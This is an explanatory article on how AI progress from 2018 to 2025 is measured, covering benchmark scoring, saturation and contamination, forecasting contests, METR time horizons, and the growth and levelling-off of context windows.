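# Measuring the pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2025: context length, reasoning models and agents

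## Language models from 2018 to 2025 and what a capability trend measures

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text comes next in a passage. Developers make one by adjusting the internal numbers of a neural network, over a very large body of writing, until its estimates are good. In 2018, language models worked with passages of a few hundred words. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that by early 2025 the strongest models could finish some software jobs that take a skilled person more than four hours.

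Few people who follow the field doubt that language models improved enormously between 2018 and 2025. The rate of improvement is harder to settle, because the models changed in kind as they improved and researchers had to change the tests along with them. Some researchers have tracked exam scores, while others have tracked the amount of text a model accepts, the length of the tasks it can finish, or a composite of many tests. Disputes about these measures often stem from how researchers converted a model's output into a number.

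### Tokens and the context window

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 1,000-word email is about 1,300 tokens and a 300-page book is roughly 100,000, according to *The Context Window*, a February 2026 newsletter article. The model computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling program picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, so a 500-token reply takes 500 runs.

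Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, introduced OpenAI's first model of this family, GPT-1, in June 2018. They wrote the aim of training as a sum to make as large as possible:

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i of the training text, Θ stands for the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), and k is the size of the context window. The sum grows when the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next, given the k tokens before it.

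A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts in one query, as stated by its developer. Text outside the window is not part of the model's calculation. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-1 on sequences of 512 tokens, or about 380 words. In a chatbot, the limit covers the whole conversation, because the software feeds the earlier messages and any attached documents back into the model each time it produces a reply. The reply also counts toward the limit as the model generates it.

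### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A language model outputs probabilities for tokens, so testers need a way to turn those probabilities into an answer. The Story Cloze Test, for example, consists of short stories with two possible endings each. Radford and colleagues joined the story to each ending, ran the network over both versions, converted the two outputs into probabilities that add up to one, and took the more probable ending as the answer. GPT-1 got 86.5% of the stories right, where guessing would give 50%. The team had first fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of the same task, so the figure is for a specialised copy of GPT-1.

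Two years later, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on new tasks without training it further, by putting the task in the prompt. The model received an instruction, some worked examples (typically 10 to 100, as many as fit in its 2,048-token context window) and then the question. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The model and the questions were the same each time, so the 6.9-point spread comes entirely from the prompt.

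Developers who publish their own results can choose prompts that favor their models. When Google launched Gemini Ultra, it reported a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, using a prompting technique that other developers did not use. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, part of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, cites this as an example of an unreliable comparison. It also notes that outside testers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers announced.

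Even a carefully run benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) states that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. (Language models did the primary drafting of that report, for the research organisation RAND, and human researchers checked and revised it.) The AI Index's estimate is slightly longer, with new, harder tests staying useful for a few years.

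Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It happens easily, because developers train on text from the web and people post test questions there. Brown and colleagues already called it a growing problem in 2020. They searched for overlaps between GPT-3's training text and its tests, found a minimal effect on most datasets, and withheld the results that contamination might have inflated or marked them with an asterisk. In 2025 the AI Index cited a study by the company Scale that found significant contamination in many models' results on GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematics problems. Contamination makes progress look faster than it is, and there is no reason to expect this to cancel out the effect of saturation, which makes progress look slower.

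### Four steps in the systems

From 2018 to 2020, the GPT models completed text. They grew from roughly 100 million parameters in GPT-1 to 1.5 billion in GPT-2 and 175 billion in GPT-3. The move away from fine-tuning over the same period changed what a score measured. GPT-1's scores measured how well the network could be adapted to a particular task. Testers could run dozens of different tests on GPT-3 without changing the model, so it became reasonable to speak of its general ability.

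OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The model behind it, GPT-3.5, had a context window of 4,096 tokens, twice that of GPT-3, but the larger change was that it answered requests instead of merely continuing a passage. Open-ended replies cannot be graded against an answer key, so Chatbot Arena, a public website, showed visitors two models' replies to the same request and asked which they preferred. It converted the votes into ratings like those used in chess. These ratings have no upper limit, so they cannot saturate as exam scores do. However, the rating of 1,385 that led the table in February 2025 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' ratings, and voters may prefer a pleasant reply to a correct one.

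Reasoning models followed when OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make these models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Test-time compute, the computation used to answer a query rather than to train the model, came to vary widely between models and between settings of the same model. Each score now reflected performance at a particular level of test-time compute, so a table that listed only percentages omitted the compute used to reach them.

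The last step was the tool-using agent, which spread through 2024 and 2025. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, where it calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result, and decides on the next step. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that let its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model move the cursor and type on a user's computer. Testers could now set whole jobs. For example, Kwa and colleagues used a task that involves finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a person nine minutes. A program scores the task from the finished files alone. Testers also began to measure the length of the jobs.

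An agent's score measures the model together with its harness, the software that supplies the tools, prompts, memory and retry rules. (Many researchers use "scaffold" to mean much the same thing.) METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do unaided, noticed the harness's effect when it replaced its own testing software with a publicly available system. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models under both setups on the same tasks. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. METR interprets this as a sign that these two were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including the prompts.

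The dates mark public releases, and the steps overlap. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, warns that a jump in scores in late 2024 has no single evident cause. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers were also using more computation to produce answers and relying more on reinforcement learning in general.

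### What goes into a trend

A capability trend is a line through the results of models from different dates. Drawing one requires choosing a quantity, a unit, a set of models, a rule for which of those models count, and a curve to fit. Kwa and colleagues at METR measured the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, in skilled-human working time. They tested 12 frontier models released from 2019 to 2025, each at or near the best performance available when it came out. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date.

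Time horizons are plotted on a logarithmic axis because they span such a wide range. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's time horizon at 2 seconds and o3's at about 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long. On an ordinary axis 11 centimetres tall, with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would sit three hundredths of a millimetre above the bottom, and changes in the early years would be invisible. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 2 seconds to 4 takes up as much room as the step from one hour to two. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each month makes a straight line on this axis, and the slope of the line gives the growth rate.

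People usually state that rate as a doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles. If it doubles every d months, it doubles 12/d times in a year, and the yearly factor is

2^(12/d)

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year (2^(12/7)). A doubling time of four months would give 8-fold growth a year (2^(12/4)). Starting from one hour, two years of growth would lead to a time horizon of about 11 hours at the first rate and 64 hours at the second. Even a modest uncertainty in the doubling time therefore makes a large difference to the growth rate. The paper's 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days corresponds to growth of between 2.9-fold and 4.6-fold a year.

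Doubling makes sense only for a quantity with a true zero and no ceiling. An exam score of 60% cannot double because the maximum is 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, has no natural zero, so Epoch AI reports its growth in points per year.

The choice of which models to include can change the measured trend. Epoch AI tried four rules. Its usual one, "SOTA on release" (state of the art), includes a model only if it scored higher than every earlier release. A second rule includes the main numbered models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. A third uses the best available score on each day, which gives a long-standing record more weight than a brief one. The fourth also uses daily scores but draws a sloping line from each record to the next, so that a company doesn't appear to progress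 faster by splitting one advance into several releases. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held under all four rules, though all four cover only leading models or companies.

Tiny differences in score can still decide whether a model counts as a record. OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on the same day. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, o1-mini has 136.64 points and counts as a record, while o1-preview has 135.77 and does not, although their margins of error overlap almost completely. Record-setting models are also somewhat more likely than others to have scored high by luck, which tends to raise the whole trend line a little. Epoch AI keeps a separate list of records for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of February 2025 is on that list with 137.63 points, although o1 had reached 142.67 two months earlier. Since September 2024, the frontier for all models has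 risen by 14 points a year, and the frontier for non-reasoning models by 6.

Practical limits also affect which models a trend includes. METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the capacity to test every release. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 by the time Kwa and colleagues wanted to test it, so they used a later model that OpenAI describes as equivalent. The measured pace also depends on the chosen starting date. In METR's January 2026 revision, the time horizon doubles every 196 days when the fit starts in 2019, but every 89 days when it starts in 2024.

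Capability scores are hardest to compare across years, model designs and benchmarks. Benchmarks saturate too quickly for one test to usefully grade both GPT-2 and a 2025 model. Reasoning models and agents get computation and tools that text completers never had, and testers may adapt the harness to the model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR did this for o1 and o1-preview. A percentage point also has no common value across benchmarks, so a rise from 60% to 70% on school arithmetic may represent a very different amount of progress from the same rise on research mathematics.

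## Exam-style benchmarks, from GLUE in 2018 to MMLU

Researchers first used exams with answer keys to compare language models. They relied on GLUE (2018), SuperGLUE (2019) and MMLU (2020). When each exam was released, the best model scored far below a human baseline, and models closed most or all of that gap within three years.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing sets of English test items into one benchmark. In nearly all the items, the model has to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences. In one task it decides whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another whether a film review is positive. Several tasks test entailment, or whether one sentence follows from another. One item pairs a news sentence about the death of Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, with the claim that Christopher Reeve had an accident. He did,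 but the news sentence doesn't imply it, so the correct label is "not entailed".

The overall GLUE score is a plain average of the nine task scores, although the tasks use different measures. The grammar task uses a correlation coefficient that runs from −1 to 1, while the film-review task uses the percentage of correct answers. A one-point rise in the average can therefore reflect quite different improvements.

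Scores on GLUE rose quickly. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that GPT-1 reached 72.8 and Google's BERT model 80.2. By early July 2019, about fifteen months after GLUE appeared, the record was 88.4, above the 87.1 scored by non-expert human annotators. However, models remained far behind people on GLUE's separate diagnostic set of hand-built sentence pairs, scoring 0.42 against 0.80 on a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 1. One pair consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird"; the second sentence entails the first, but the first does not entail the second. Still, people watched the overall score. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how the field came to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress, well beyond the nine tasks in it.

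A team that included most of GLUE's creators built SuperGLUE to replace it. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and chose six more from about 30 proposals. In one new task, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts, such as "board" in "room and board" and in a sentence about nailing boards over windows. The team ran a BERT-based model on the candidate tasks and dropped those that were too easy for it. New benchmarks often start with low scores partly because their designers pick items that the best current model fails.

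When SuperGLUE launched in May 2019, the best baseline, a BERT model with extra training, scored 71.5 against a human estimate of 89.8. A program that always gave the most common answer would have scored 47.1, so BERT had already closed more than half the gap between that score and the human estimate. Wang and colleagues expected the remaining gaps to be hard to close. By September 2020 another group of researchers described performance on SuperGLUE as "essentially human-level", citing a 2019 paper.

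### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) argued that models learn a great deal about specialised subjects from books and websites, and that existing benchmarks tested almost none of it. The paper introduced MMLU, an exam with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. An easy question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100. A hard one describes a patient whose blood calcium is low after thyroid surgery, and the model has to pick which of four blood vessels the surgeon damaged.

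Every MMLU question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The expert baseline of 89.8% is much less reliable, because Hendrycks and colleagues estimated it from the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile, such as 87% on the US medical licensing exam, and made what they call an educated guess where no such figure existed.

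The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Its results ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, which is hardly better than guessing. The three smaller versions, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, all scored between 24.9% and 26.0%. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the test would probably be "an enduring and informative goalpost". It did outlast GLUE and SuperGLUE, but by March 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, only 3.4 points below the expert estimate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) records this as the best result at the time. Later models competed within that narrow range or slightly above it, where a different prompt can change which model scores higher.

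### What a percentage point is worth

MMLU went from 43.9% to 86.4% in two and a half years, but the points along the way were not equally hard to gain. One reason is the guessing floor. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Its expected score p on a four-option test is then

p = k + 0.25(1 − k), which gives k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75

The assumption is crude, since a model can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer. It still changes the picture at the low end:

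| Model or group | Test procedure | Score | Corrected for guessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters (2020) | up to five worked examples in the prompt | 26.0% | 1% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Crowd workers (2020) | – | 34.5% | 13% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (2020) | no examples | 37.7% | 17% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (2020) | up to five examples | 43.9% | 25% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
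| GPT-4 (2023) | five examples | 86.4% | 82% | Steinhardt |
| Experts (estimate) | – | 89.8% | 86% | Hendrycks and colleagues |

By this measure, GPT-4 scored more than three times as high as the largest GPT-3, although its raw score was less than twice as high.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the score that a perfect model would get. If, for example, the key is wrong for 4% of the questions, a model that always gives the true answer scores 96%, and a model at 90% has six points left to gain instead of ten. A model scoring well above 96% would have to be reproducing the key's mistakes, perhaps after seeing them in training. MMLU is exposed to this because students collected its questions by hand from free sources online. Ambiguous questions also lower the score a model can be expected to reach. On SuperGLUE's word-meaning task, human annotators agreed with the key only 80% of the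 time.

Between the floor and the ceiling, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. A common formula for it is

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−s(θ − b)))

where c is the guessing floor, d is the ceiling, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and s sets how steep the curve is. When a model is much too weak for the test, improvements hardly affect its score. In the middle range the score climbs fast, and near the ceiling it flattens again. The three smaller GPT-3 models sat on the flat lower part. They differed nearly fivefold in size and MMLU could not tell them apart, while on two older benchmarks, HellaSwag and SuperGLUE, Hendrycks and colleagues saw steadier improvement with size. (The Epoch Capabilities Index also has to deal with the flat ends of these curves.)

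Odds make the effect easier to see. The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers for each wrong one, or p/(1 − p). Leaving floors and label errors aside, a model has odds of 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%. Going from 50% to 51% raises the odds by 4%, while going from 90% to 91% raises them by 12%, about three times as much. An improvement that multiplies the odds by 1.5 lifts a model from 50% to 60%, but lifts a model at 90% only to 93.1%. Someone reading the raw percentages would conclude that progress had slowed to about a third of its earlier pace.

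### How test procedures changed

Testing methods also changed between 2018 and 2023. For GLUE and SuperGLUE, testers fine-tuned the model for each task. Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of BERT for every SuperGLUE task, and found that training it first on a large entailment dataset raised its score on a smaller entailment task from 71.6% to 79.0%.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU for models that had not trained on the task. Every prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model's answer is the letter, from A to D, to which it assigns the highest probability as the next token. As on TriviaQA, worked examples helped the largest GPT-3, raising its score from 37.7% with none to 43.9% with up to five. Fine-tuning still had an advantage. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%, higher than the largest GPT-3, which was sixteen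 times its size.

Published scores from the same period can therefore look contradictory. *UL2* (2022) compares several models on MMLU with no examples in the prompt, and the best of them scored 39.2%. GPT-3 had scored 43.9% two years earlier, but 37.7% when it was also given no examples.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which became common after MMLU appeared, has the model write out its working before it answers. MMLU's original procedure doesn't allow this, because the model must answer with a letter immediately. This made calculation harder. Nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects were in science and mathematics. GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

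Developers can also train a model on its own step-by-step solutions, keeping only those that reach the right answer. Steinhardt cites a 2022 study in which a similar technique raised a score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 74% to 82%. Tools can raise a score even more. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the best result Steinhardt accepted for mid-2023 was 69.6%. Weeks later, another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Readers of his post disagreed about whether this should count, since the competitions forbid calculators and a short script can try a thousand candidate answers.

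GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU is easier to interpret because it came from a prompt with five examples, no chain of thought and no lookup of outside documents, which is close to the procedure behind GPT-3's 43.9%. A change of prompting method therefore cannot explain the rise, though the comparison provides little evidence about contamination.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. MATH problems require a written answer rather than a multiple-choice one, so guessing rarely works, and the best model at the time scored 6.9% on them. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each benchmark. They gave probability distributions for the best score as of 30 June of each year from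 2022 to 2025.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first set of forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (classifying images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

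The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. In odds, the forecasts were too low by a factor of seven for MATH and, after the correction for guessing, about 1.7 for MMLU. The forecasters had expected scores on MATH to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 that they expected it so soon.

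Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The average payout was about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But he had also paid a respected group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit. The score that models reached in 2022 was already near the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who had published his own predictions, commented that a wider limit might have fixed his MMLU forecast but very probably not his MATH forecast.

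Much of the forecasting error arose because MATH scores were at 6.9%, near the flat lower end of the curve, where past scores give little indication of how steep the climb will be. The early scores also came from an older procedure. A reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that the only MATH results in 2021 were for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and for GPT-3 with a few examples, without chain of thought. Extrapolating from those results could not have predicted the effect of training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical material, as Google did with Minerva, the model that reached 50.3%.

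Timing also affected how accurate the forecasts looked, because Google published the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day they came due. Had they come due a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Records move in jumps, so a forecast for one date can be badly wrong even when the forecaster has a reasonable view of the longer trend.

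Some forecasts for the next year were more accurate. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022, when he knew about Minerva, and the results for June 2023 (69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU) fell well inside his distributions. Forecasts from the Metaculus forecasting site were slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters again missed the MMLU result, with a median forecast of 72.5%. Steinhardt had said in advance that this was too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given about 74%.

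He then tried to explain the gain on MATH, which he put at 18 points. As a rough guess, he attributed 11 points to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva and 8 to training on step-by-step solutions, then subtracted one because GPT-4 had less specialised mathematical training. If that is about right, nearly half of a year's progress on the benchmark came from a technique that its users had meant only to tidy up the format of the answers.

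Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In a 2022 tournament, specialists gave probabilities of 21.4% and 25% to the results that models later achieved on MATH and MMLU, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters, who have strong records on general questions, gave 9.3% and 7.2%. Extrapolation can still be useful. Across all 38 questions that the institute could score, which also covered climate technology and weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat a program that simply continued the current trend. Many of those questions concerned quantities that change slowly, unlike the record score on MATH.

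Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews 421 people's forecasts for five benchmarks, and most of the median forecasts were close. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were looking only a year ahead, and many probably knew that scores on that test had recently jumped from 2% to 24%. They were still 20 points too low on a set of cybersecurity tasks. For the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores were in the steep middle part of the S-curve and would soon reach the top. The median forecast was 88%, and the result was 80.9%.

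### Humanity's Last Exam

As models outgrew MMLU, test designers moved to questions that few people can answer. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 of them, at the limits of expert knowledge in mathematics, the natural sciences, engineering and the humanities. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that leading models often scored below 10% in early 2025. By June 2026 the exam's website listed Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 above 40%, which Jedlička still places below human experts. A rise from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by six. Scores in this range rise faster for the same improvement, so another sixfold increase in the odds would lift a model from 40% to 80%.

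## The advertised context window, from 512 tokens to millions

Context window sizes, unlike exam scores, have no fixed upper limit, and developers publish them in their documentation, so nobody has to run a test to find them. The window grew by a factor of almost 20,000 in less than seven years, from GPT-1 to Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

| Model | Developer | Date | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
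| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 512 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1,024 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 2,048 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | November 2022 | 4,096 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 8,192, or 32,768 in a larger version |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 100,000 |
| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | November 2023 | 200,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | February 2024 | 1 million |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, extended | Google | May 2024 | 2 million |
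| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 10 million |

Until GPT-4, OpenAI roughly doubled the context window with each generation. Its competitors made the bigger jumps. In July 2023, Claude 2 could take in a whole book, compared with about 25 pages for the standard GPT-4. Llama 4 Scout's window would hold a hundred books of that length.

The advertised number overstates how much a user can put in, because the reply also counts toward the limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for its September 2026 flagship, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000. The remaining 128,000 tokens are the maximum output. The limit can also depend on the product. According to AI Toolbox's *Gemini context window token limits 2026* (2026), Google's current models accept about a million tokens through the API, while free users of the Gemini app get 32,000.

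### What limits the window

The models in the table are transformers, a type of neural network built around an operation called attention. In each layer, attention compares every token with all the tokens before it and uses the results to decide how much each earlier token should influence the current one. A text of n tokens has about n²/2 such pairs, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons. A transformer also does work on each token separately, and this grows only in proportion to the length. If the network represents a token with d numbers, a standard layer needs roughly

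24nd² + 2n²d

operations, where the second term is attention. Attention's share relative to the rest is therefore n/(12d). GPT-3 has d = 12,288. With ordinary attention in every layer, a network of that width would spend only 1.4% as much work on attention as on everything else at GPT-3's own limit of 2,048 tokens. The two would be equal at about 147,000 tokens, and at a million tokens attention would take nearly seven times as much work as the rest. The square law is thus a serious obstacle to million-token windows, but it explains little about why the windows of 2020 were so short.

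Memory was a problem much earlier. The usual attention software stored the full n-by-n table of comparisons until a 2022 method, FlashAttention, produced the same result by working in blocks, without storing the whole table. Designers have also reduced the number of comparisons. The primer *Gemma 4* describes how Google's model of that name alternates layers of full attention with layers that compare each token only with its near neighbours. Other models use sparse attention, in which the network selects a limited number of earlier tokens to compare with each token.

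A model also needs memory while it writes. For every token in the window it keeps two sets of numbers per layer, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time it adds a token. The size of this store, the KV cache, is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the heads are parallel copies of the attention operation. GPT-3 has 96 layers and 96 heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that comes to 4.7 megabytes per token, or 4.7 terabytes for a million tokens. Later designs let several heads share one set of keys and values. With 80 layers and 8 shared sets, a million tokens need about 328 gigabytes, which is still four times the memory of an 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

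The Chinese developer DeepSeek shrank the cache much further. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model's cache takes roughly 2% of the space that an established design with 8 shared sets would need. Compared with the company's previous model, V3.2, the larger version of V4 uses 10% of the cache memory at a million tokens and 27% of the computation for each new token.

Position encoding set a harder limit on the early models. Attention by itself does not account for word order, so designers have to supply each token's position. GPT-1 learned a separate set of numbers for each of its 512 positions and had none for a 513th. Most later models use rotary encoding, which rotates each token's numbers by an angle proportional to its position. A comparison between two tokens then depends on the distance between them. The formula can be applied at any length, but accuracy drops at distances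 that never occurred in training. Developers can reduce the drop by rescaling the angles so that a longer text stays within the range used in training.

Developers can also train on longer texts, but few exist. A million tokens is ten 300-page books, far longer than almost any web page. Developers can join unrelated documents to reach that length, but then a passage has no connection to text half a million tokens earlier for the network to learn. They therefore do most of the training on short sequences and add a later stage with long ones. Alibaba combined several of these methods to reach a million tokens in early 2025. Its *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes additional long-text training, a way to extend the length further without training, and sparse attention to reduce the computation needed to run the model.

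### Epoch AI's estimate of 30-fold growth a year

The most widely quoted growth rate for context windows comes from Epoch AI, which found that the longest windows had grown by about 30 times a year since mid-2023. Its researchers took window sizes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and release dates from their own database. This gave them 123 models, the latest from June 2025. They kept a model only if its window was among the ten longest at the time of its release. Then they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the window length:

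log₁₀ L = a + bt

Here L is the window in tokens, t is the release date in years, and b is the slope. The window grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year, so growth of 30 times a year means a slope of about 1.48. At that rate the window doubles every two and a half months.

The line's R² is 0.76, so release date accounts for 76% of the variation in the logarithm of window length among the selected models. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers used a bootstrap, which meant drawing 1,000 random samples from their data, with repeats allowed, and fitting the line again to each. The 90% interval was growth of 10 to 50 times a year, equivalent to a doubling time of about two to three and a half months.

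The selection rule probably makes the line somewhat too steep, because low early points pull down its left end. The data begin in May 2023, with no earlier models for comparison, so almost any early model ranked among the ten longest. The first eleven all qualified, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, which had windows of only about 4,000 tokens. Later models needed much longer windows to qualify, and Llama 3, with 8,000 tokens, did not in April 2024.

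Seven of the ten models that qualified after August 2024 are versions of Google's Gemini. A bootstrap treats each model as separate evidence, although a company that has built one model with a million-token window will often give the next version the same window. The true uncertainty is therefore likely to be wider than 10 to 50.

The choice of dates has an even larger effect. Going from one model to another with a later date, the yearly growth is (L₂/L₁)^(1/T), where T is the time between them in years:

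| From | To | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, June 2018 | GPT-4 (8,192), March 2023 | 16× | 1.8× |
| GPT-1, June 2018 | GPT-4 (32,768), March 2023 | 64× | 2.4× |
| GPT-4 (32,768), March 2023 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2 million), May 2024 | 61× | 34× |
| Claude 2, July 2023 | Llama 4 Scout, April 2025 | 100× | 14× |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2 million), May 2024 | Llama 4 Scout, April 2025 | 5× | 5.8× |
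| GPT-1, June 2018 | Llama 4 Scout, April 2025 | 19,531× | 4.2× |

In the five years before GPT-4, the advertised context window doubled about every 14 months. Nearly all of the fast growth happened in the 14 months after GPT-4, so a trend line that mostly covers those months will be steep. Even the last two rows depend heavily on Llama 4 Scout, whose window is five times as long as any other in Epoch AI's data.

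### The levelling-off

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a million-token window in June 2025. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated, 30 times a year, the leading models' windows would have reached about 124 million tokens by November 2026. Even at 10 times a year, the bottom of the interval, they would have reached 26 million.

The large developers' flagship models still had context windows of about one million tokens. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million for both Claude Fable 5.2, its model for the most demanding work, and its smallest current model. TecAdmin (2026), a technical website that compiled the details from the vendors' pages, lists 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, and 1 million for all four Gemini 4 models.

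Google's window had shrunk. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 2 million tokens in May 2024, as did an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro the following February. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* gives a window of up to 1 million, as does the August 2026 card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). OpenAI's window rose to a million tokens with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, then fell to 400,000 with GPT-5 that August. GPT-5.2, released in December, also had a 400,000-token window, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*.

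Other developers caught up while the record barely moved. Anthropic, which had stayed at 200,000 tokens since Claude 2.1, raised its limit to a million in August 2025, according to *Anthropic Claude artık 1 milyon token’lik bağlam kapasitesine sahip*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. By early 2026, *The million token models* (2026), from the newsletter AI Central, listed five models from five companies with million-token windows and concluded that window size no longer distinguished models. A trend line through typical flagships would therefore show growth until early 2026, but a line through the record would be almost flat from May 2024, apart from Llama 4 Scout. General capability kept rising in the meantime, so window size had become a poor guide to a model's quality.

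### Why flagships stayed near one million tokens

Cost, not just technical limits, helps explain the plateau. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window in 2024 but did not release it because it cost too much to run.

OpenAI's prices illustrate how these costs reach customers. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, but the price doubles for the entire prompt if it exceeds 272,000 tokens. Filling the input limit once costs $18.44. Agents add to the cost because they send their whole history back to the model at every step. OpenAI discounts text that the model has already processed to $1 per million tokens, or $2 for long prompts. Even with the discount, rereading 900,000 tokens of history at each of 100 steps costs $180, compared with $10 for 100,000 tokens.

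Long inputs also take time to process. According to AI Central, a model may need more than two minutes to read a full window before producing the first word of its reply, which rules out most interactive uses.

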